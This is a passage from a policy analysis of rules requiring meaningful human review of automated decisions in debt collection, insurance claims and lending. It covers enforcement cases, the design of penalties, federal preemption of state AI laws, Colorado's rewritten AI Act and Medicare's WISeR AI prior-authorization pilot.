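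In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) ruled that the law firm had broken federal debt-collection law. The firm argued that staff and software had already checked the data several times. McNulty accepted that a firm may automate this work, but wrote, "Whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it." After an appeal, the court ruled for Bock again, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*.

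The case also offers evidence on whether competition leads firms to cut review. Pressler told the court that debt collection was "a competitive business" and that its standardized method was the "secret sauce" that gave it an advantage over rivals. It was defending the whole automated process, not just the four-second review.

### What the orders required

The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) lists what a lawyer at the Hanna firm must do before suing someone over a debt. The lawyer must open the person's file in software that logs access, and read original account documents showing the name, the amount owed and part of the account number. The lawyer must then confirm, using methods that have proved reliable, that the deadline for suing has not passed, that the debt has not been wiped out in bankruptcy, and that the firm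 has the right person and address. Finally, the lawyer must certify that the suit complies with the order.

This is close to the rule suggested earlier for insurers, because each step leaves something an examiner can check. But the order sets no minimum review time and does not require the lawyer to record which facts justify the suit, so a lawyer could open the documents, glance at them and certify.

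The CFPB imposed similar requirements on Pressler in 2016, after finding that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The order requires the firm to obtain and review specific documents before it sues, and to keep electronic records showing that it follows the procedures.

Neither order required the law firm to repay the people it had sued, although the CFPB had asked for repayment in its complaint against Hanna. Some of those people may still have received money, because the CFPB had separately ordered three of Hanna's clients to refund millions of dollars to consumers.

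### Whether practice changed

In a statement that American Banker published as *Law Firm Responds to CFPB's Legal Action*, Pressler said the fundamentals of its process "remain unchanged." It compared its lawyers to a doctor who makes a quick diagnosis after a nurse has done the tests. It also said it had already adopted the record-keeping the CFPB wanted. If so, the firm's records should now show whether its lawyers read the documents, but the CFPB would have to check them. Hanna had to send the CFPB compliance reports after 90 days and after a year, but the order did not require anyone to publish them.

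A later case suggests that the Hanna and Pressler orders did not stop the practice elsewhere. In May 2019, three years after those orders, the CFPB alleged in its *Complaint* (2019) that Forster & Garbus, another law firm, had relied on support staff, automation and cursory review to collect more than 99,000 debts since at least January 2014.

The CFPB's *Forster & Garbus, LLP* describes the resulting January 2023 order, which required a lawyer to review documents before each new suit and imposed a $100,000 penalty. The order was stricter than the earlier two in one respect, because, according to the CFPB, the firm had 120 days to certify that its pending suits met the new requirements or drop them. This gave some protection to people the firm had already sued and gave the firm a reason to do the reviews.

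The CFPB has also lost a case of this kind. Its *Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A* records that the agency sued a firm over collection letters that allegedly misrepresented lawyers' involvement. In 2018 an advisory jury found that the CFPB had not proved that lawyers were not meaningfully involved, and the judge entered judgment for the firm. Proving a lack of "meaningful" involvement is harder than proving that a lawyer never opened a file, so a regulator held to that standard can lose even after detecting a practice it considers illegal, which lowers p.

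| Firm | Alleged practice | Regulator sued | Order | Penalty | Penalty per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 2009–2013 | July 2014 | January 2016 | $3.1 million | About $9 |
| Pressler | 2009–2014 | No suit | 2016 | $1 million | $5 at most |
| Forster & Garbus | From January 2014 or earlier | May 2019 | January 2023 | $100,000 | About $1 |
| UMR | From August 2015 | July 2023 | March 2025 | 10% of drug-screen payments | $6.89 on the basic payment |

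The Pressler figure is based on at least 200,000 suits, since the CFPB counted "hundreds of thousands." New Century, the debt buyer that hired the firm, paid another $1.5 million.

If Hanna's lawyers had spent five minutes on each suit instead of one, the extra four minutes would have cost $10 per suit at $150 an hour. The penalty was less than that, at $9 per suit, even before accounting for the chance that the CFPB would never have acted. The orders also raised the firms' future costs by requiring more review, which may have mattered more to them than the penalties.

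### A fine that cannot deter

Florida's failed bill on insurance claims would have set new fines for workers' compensation carriers, the insurers that pay for injuries at work. In its December 2025 analysis, staff of the Florida House of Representatives gave these limits:

| Type of violation | Maximum fine for each | Maximum for all violations from the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Not willful | $2,500 | $10,000 |
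| Willful | $20,000 | $100,000 |

A carrier would have reached the first cap after four violations and the second after five. Any further violations from the same action would have cost it nothing.

Suppose a carrier denies 300,000 claims without review and saves the $3.75 million estimated earlier as the cost of five-minute reviews. A fine capped at $10,000 or $100,000 could not deter this carrier even if the state caught it every time, because the savings are 375 times the smaller fine and 37.5 times the larger one.

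Few workers' compensation carriers would deny that many claims, but the caps are too low even for carriers that deny far fewer. Each skipped review saves $12.50, so a carrier certain to pay the $100,000 still saves money overall if it skips more than 8,000 reviews. If the chance of paying is 10%, it saves money on average after skipping more than 800.

The total fine depends heavily on what counts as "the same action." If the state treated every denial as a separate action, the caps would not limit the combined total, and fines of $2,500 each could reach $750 million. If a single decision to automate denials counted as one action, the carrier would pay at most $100,000. A drafter should define the phrase in the text.

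The bill created these fines only for workers' compensation carriers. For other insurers, Florida's insurance code already allowed fines, repayment, orders to stop a practice, and suspension or loss of the right to do business.

### Comparing the sanctions

| Sanction | Main strength | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for each claim | Rises with the number of unexamined cases | A flat amount is too low for large claims or too high for small ones |
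| Repayment of gains | Compensates the people affected | Does not deter by itself unless detection is certain |
| Private lawsuits | Do not depend on a regulator | Few people know they have a case |
| Personal responsibility | Reaches the people who set the policy | May fall on junior reviewers instead |
| Loss of license | Large enough to deter any firm | Harms customers, so regulators rarely have reason to use it |

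**Fines for each claim.** Suppose Florida's $2,500 fine applied to every unexamined denial, without a cap. For a $135 nerve test, skipping review saves the insurer $12.50 in labor and, if 10% of the denials are wrong, an average of $13.50 in payments. The fine would outweigh this $26 saving if the chance of detection were above about 1%. In the nursing-facility example, however, the insurer avoids $600,000 in payments on 120 denials if half of the standing denials are wrong. That is $5,000 per denial, so the fine would not deter the insurer even if detection were certain.

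A legislature could instead set the fine at ten times the payment in dispute, or $1,350 for the nerve test and $160,000 for a $16,000 stay. These fines would deter insurers if the chance of being fined were above roughly 2% and 3%, respectively. Insurers could fairly object that 300,000 fines of $1,350 come to $405 million, which might bankrupt a company or which a court might find excessive. They might also approve doubtful claims to avoid being fined, which would raise their customers' premiums. The fine should therefore apply only to denials that nobody examined, so that an insurer can always avoid it by doing the review.

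**Repayment of gains.** A firm that gains $3.75 million and has to return it only if caught loses nothing by trying. With a 10% chance of detection, it expects to repay $375,000, so the repayment would have to be ten times the gain to deter it. An insurer that pays patients what it owed them also keeps whatever it saved on reviewers' time. If an employer funds the plan, as UMR's clients do, the company that skipped the review may not bear any of the repayment.

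Repayment is still worth ordering, because a fine that goes to the government doesn't help a patient with an unpaid bill. But legislators should add it to a penalty rather than treat it as one. Regulators may also reduce a penalty for cooperation, as the Hamburg authority did in its credit card case. These reductions make the most sense for firms that report their own violations, because self-reporting raises the chance of detection.

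**Private lawsuits.** Bock's lawsuit revealed the four-second figure two years before the CFPB's order against the same firm. But the law Bock used limits the extra damages in an individual case to $1,000, on top of any actual loss and legal fees. In a class action, the limit for the rest of the class is $500,000 or 1% of the firm's net worth, whichever is lower. For a firm that filed 350,000 suits, as Hanna did, $500,000 is $1.43 per suit. Few members of employer health plans sue over a $135 test, and those who do can generally recover the benefit they were owed but not punitive damages, so their lawsuits have the same weakness as repayment.

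Higher damages would make more cases worth bringing. Firms object that this would also encourage suits over paperwork errors, and that the cost of defending them could push a firm to settle even when its reviewers had done their jobs. A legislature could limit the higher damages to cases where the firm's own log shows that nobody opened the file.

**Personal responsibility.** The Hanna order made the firm and its three main partners jointly responsible for the $3.1 million, so the CFPB could have collected all of it from any one of them. They could not claim it on insurance or deduct it from their taxes. The CFPB had alleged that all three partners knew of and approved the firm's practices.

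Personal penalties can be much smaller than company penalties and still deter, because a manager receives only part of the gain. If cutting review earns the company $3.75 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the company's fine must exceed $37.5 million. If the manager gets a $50,000 bonus for the same cut, a personal fine of just over $500,000 is enough. This works only if the company cannot reimburse the manager.

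Blame could fall on whoever signed the denial, a risk Green warns of in human oversight generally. A doctor with a queue of 60,000 claims did not choose the workload. A rule could avoid this by requiring a named executive to certify each year that reviewers have enough time to examine their cases, and by penalizing that executive if the logs show otherwise. Executives could check this without following the work of thousands of employees by reading a monthly report of review times, similar to what Cigna's managers already produced.

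An insurer that loses its license loses its whole business, so this penalty easily exceeds any saving. But closing a large insurer would force its members to find new coverage, perhaps in the middle of treatment, and the insurer knows that a regulator will hesitate to revoke its license. If losing the license would cost $500 million but the chance of losing it is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000, far less than $3.75 million.

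A narrower ban is easier to carry out. CMS can already suspend a Medicare Advantage plan's right to enroll new members while existing members keep their coverage. A state could similarly bar an insurer from using software to recommend denials until an examiner confirms that people are reviewing its denials. The insurer would then lose the labor savings that led it to cut review, and patients could keep their coverage.

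## Keeping a minimum in force

Even a large penalty does not protect people the rule does not cover, and a legislature or agency can weaken or withdraw a rule after adopting it. Human review requirements have had both problems since 2025.

### Workers the states cannot protect

The largest gap in coverage comes from ERISA and long predates AI-assisted claims decisions. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. It makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, but states may not treat an employer's plan as an insurance company. Whether state insurance law applies therefore depends largely on who pays the claims. If an employer buys a policy, the state can regulate the insurer that sold it. If the employer pays the claims itself, the plan is self-insured and most state insurance law does not apply, even if the employer hires the same insurer to process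 the claims.

Illinois's requirement that a clinical peer decide a case does not apply to employers' self-insured plans. Two neighbors could carry cards from the same insurer and receive the same denial from the same office, but the requirement would not cover the one whose employer self-insures. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, so even the strictest state law leaves most of them out.

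An insurer that handles both kinds of plan might find it simpler to review every denial as the state requires. But it already knows which plan each member belongs to, and separating the files first would save reviewers' time.

Only the federal government can close this gap. ERISA requires "full and fair" review. The Labor Department used that standard against UMR but has not explained what it requires when AI takes part in a decision. ERISA also obliges employers to act in members' interests and monitor the companies they hire. As KFF notes, these duties have rarely been applied to health plans, and members have not yet won a case against an employer for breaching them. An employer can use its contract with the administrator to require review of its workers' denied claims, but nothing compels it to.

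### What an executive order can do to a state law

Where state rules do apply, they also face pressure from Washington. In 2025 House Republicans added a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* reports that Congress failed at least twice to pass such a moratorium before the president acted.

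President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy in place of 50 different sets of state rules. But the order cannot itself void a state law, because an executive order only directs the federal government's own staff. Under the Constitution, a state law gives way to a federal statute, a treaty, or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, expected a challenge to the order to succeed, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*.

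The order instead works indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department created it in January 2026. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. It also asked agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws while they receive the money. A state that accepted those terms would keep its review law, but an insurer could ignore it while the grant lasted.

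The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. In July 2026 the commission proposed a statement that federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

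State insurance rules, unlike state lending rules, have an extra defense against these tactics. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law regulating insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. The Federal Trade Commission Act also applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. The commission's theory therefore looks weaker against a state law on claim denials than against a general AI law.

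### How Colorado's law shrank

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the broadest state law of its kind, required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending and gave people a right to appeal. The state had already delayed the law's start to June 2026 when Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9 to block it. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups.

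Colorado's attorney general soon joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the judge to suspend the law's deadlines because legislators might replace it. The judge then shielded companies from penalties for violations until two weeks after any ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. On May 14, before any ruling, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the duties of care and the risk assessments, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Industry had opposed the original law from the start, so the lawsuit is probably not the only reason Colorado replaced it.

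The rewrite kept human review and defines it well. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to override the decision, who considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output." A doctor who denied 50 claims with one click would not meet that definition. The act covers lending and insurance, including underwriting and pricing, which the state health laws leave out.

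But the duty itself is weak. From January 1, 2027, a company must offer the review only after an adverse decision, only if the person asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable." If that phrase means profitable, a lender could refuse any unprofitable review. Those are the reviews that require a legal minimum, because firms would do the profitable ones anyway. The attorney general must issue rules by the same date, and could close this loophole by comparing the cost of a review with the amount at stake.

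Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. A lender caught skipping reviews might therefore complete the overdue ones and pay no penalty. The sanction in the deterrence condition would then be zero, however likely detection was.

### Congress in December 2026

In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." It would leave in place "laws of general applicability," including those that prevent fraud and protect consumers. It would also stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

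The wording of a review law could decide whether it fits this exception. Suppose one state requires a clinician to review a claim only if AI helped process it, and another requires a clinician to review every claim before the insurer denies it. An insurer could challenge the first law as a burden on AI, because a denial made without AI would need no such review. That argument fails against the second law, which applies whether or not the insurer uses AI.

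Congress has not adopted the framework. A draft bill in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The leading proposal now is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for companies that deploy AI, so most requirements for lenders and insurers would stand. Those requirements are less certain to stand for a company that builds its own software, because a court might treat it as a developer.

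Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed on November 19 that federal law set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes that proposal more likely to advance, though the president could veto it. As of Broadband Breakfast's report on November 29, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

### Why Republican-led states pass these laws

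Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas restricted insurers' use of AI in 2025. Nebraska and Texas have Republican governors. Georgia and Iowa followed in 2026, after the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also proposed limits on AI in claims.

Voters' concerns are a large part of the explanation. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters said they were very or extremely concerned about AI, as did just over three in five Republicans. A KFF poll the next month found widespread discontent with prior authorization. The American Medical Association also supports state rules. Legislators can also vote for such a law to express a complaint about insurers, without taking a position on the AI industry.

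These laws can have broad support and still be weak. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen require a person to sign off on AI decisions without specifying what that means. If a signature is enough to comply, an insurer has little reason to spend money fighting the rule.

### Lending rules and guidance

In American lending, the most durable minimum is the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 and 2023 circulars that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty. The circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without Congress. The duty would remain, because it is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself. Colorado's new law builds on that duty by letting lenders use their federal notice to meet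 the state's notice requirement, if it contains all the information the state requires.

Protection against disparate impact has proved less secure. The bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove it from Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Applicants refused credit cards or personal loans have no such second statute. After the bureau's proposal, Cobalt Intelligence reported that federal law no longer recognizes the theory in lending, which is too broad a claim for mortgages.

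Bank regulators also issue guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or break the law by relying on a faulty model. Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, reports that the Federal Reserve's 2026 letter, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. Monitaur benefits if banks see this exclusion as a gap. A conventional credit score is neither generative nor agentic, so the exclusion matters more for newer systems that read an applicant's documents and recommend a decision. Model-risk guidance is mainly about testing the model, so a bank could follow it without ever having a person look at a refused application.

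### Delay in Europe and loosening in Britain

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed them, by 16 months according to Monitaur, which moves the start to December 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to European lenders, so refused applicants can ask for a person to intervene.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, a company could leave a significant decision entirely to software only if a contract required it, the law authorized it or the person consented. Now most other legal grounds for using personal data are also sufficient. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the change helps lenders more than life insurers.

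Under the British act, a company must still tell people about an automated decision and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also states that a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement," which puts into statute what European authorities had said only in guidance. A person refused a loan in Britain has therefore lost some protection against an automated refusal but can still demand that a person reconsider it.

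### Medicare's own AI screening

The federal government is also testing AI screening in traditional Medicare, which it runs itself and which has required prior authorization for only a few services. On January 1, 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A different technology company screens requests in each state. According to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025), doctors may skip the advance request, but Medicare then reviews the claim after treatment.

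According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a clinician must review every denial. But the AI companies get a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS cuts their pay if they score badly on quality.

Suppose a company's share is 10% and an injection costs Medicare $1,000. The company earns $100 from a denial that stands and nothing from an approval. If patients appealed and won as often as in the nursing-facility study, the company would lose its payment on about 17% of denials and still average $83 per denial. The quality adjustments would have to be large to outweigh that. CMS normally pays its regional claims contractors for the cost of their reviews instead, so they have no reason to prefer a denial.

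The early months went badly. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, despite a three-day limit for decisions. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters at all. Ohio's had not opened its online portal a month after the original deadline. CMS also questioned denial patterns in Washington State. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

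The public learned this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the records. The group's article, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients in those records. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials is hard to interpret without the number of requests, and none of these findings shows how long clinicians spent on a denial. CMS could determine that from the contractors' time stamps.

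Federal officials defend the program as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The best evidence for their case is an October 2026 JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. In the program's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*).

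Delay could explain some of that fall. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete. If every procedure happened four weeks late, a count over the first 26 weeks would miss four weeks' worth, or 15%, even if Medicare eventually approved them all. Counts from the second half of 2026 would help distinguish postponed care from avoided care. Someone would have to examine the refused patients' files to learn whether the avoided care was wasteful.

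CMS set WISeR's minimum in its rules for contractors, which it can revise more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Congress could also end the program through the next spending law, since the current one expires on December 11, 2026. A Republican-led House committee had already approved a ban on funding the program when senators voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal.

The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that contractors could present WISeR as the federally accepted standard, which would make stricter state rules harder to defend. If that happens, a safeguard that leaves payment for denials in place could become the model for private insurers.

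### One national standard or many

State legislatures adopted 280 AI-related bills in 2026, up from 227 the year before, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). Most don't concern insurance or loans, but companies still have to check which ones apply. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, argues that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the larger insurers' association, also wants a national approach.

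This argument is stronger for notices than for review. If two states require different wording in a denial letter, an insurer needs two letters. But if one state requires a clinician to read the file and another requires only a signature, the insurer can comply with both by having a clinician read every file, so its real objection is to the cost of the stricter rule.

A better argument for a national standard is that it could cover the self-insured plans that states cannot reach. The result would depend on what the federal law did to state rules. Suppose one state requires reviewers to spend an average of five minutes on each denial, another requires one minute, and Congress considers a national minimum of two:

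| Required minutes per denial | Now | Federal rule replaces state rules | Federal rule is a floor | State rules barred, no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter state | 5 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Weaker state | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| State with no rule | None | 2 | 2 | None |
| Self-insured plans | None | 2 | 2 | None |

People in the stricter state lose protection if the federal rule replaces their own, but everyone else in the table gains some. A single standard lower than California's could therefore still protect more people than the current mix of state rules does. The moratorium that the Senate rejected would have led to the outcome in the last column. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sees that outcome as the real alternative to state rules. He told KFF Health News that the question is "should it be state or not at all?"

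### Which minimums have survived

The rules that were replaced, postponed or dropped were mostly ones that had not yet taken effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before the start date, and the EU postponed duties that did not yet apply to any company. In 2024, CMS proposed protections against biased AI in Medicare Advantage, but the next administration never finalized them. Opponents only had to delay these rules, and companies had not yet hired reviewers or changed their systems to comply.

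By contrast, CMS's requirement that a health professional review Medicare Advantage denials took effect in January 2024 and outlasted a change of administration. Because it is a formal regulation, CMS would need another rulemaking to repeal it, and insurers that say they already comply have little reason to ask for one. State laws on health claims have also survived, partly because Congress has refused to override them, they have support in both parties, and states have long had authority over insurance. Lenders' duty to give reasons has lasted because it is in a statute.

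Being in force did not always protect a rule. Britain loosened one that companies had followed for years, and American regulators dropped disparate impact from their lending rules after decades of using it. Britain still kept the right to human intervention, and Colorado kept a right to review but not most of the act around it. Both rights apply only if the person asks, which makes them easy for companies to accept. A legislature that wants review before every refusal should expect more resistance, and an early start date would give opponents less time to weaken the requirement before it takes effect.
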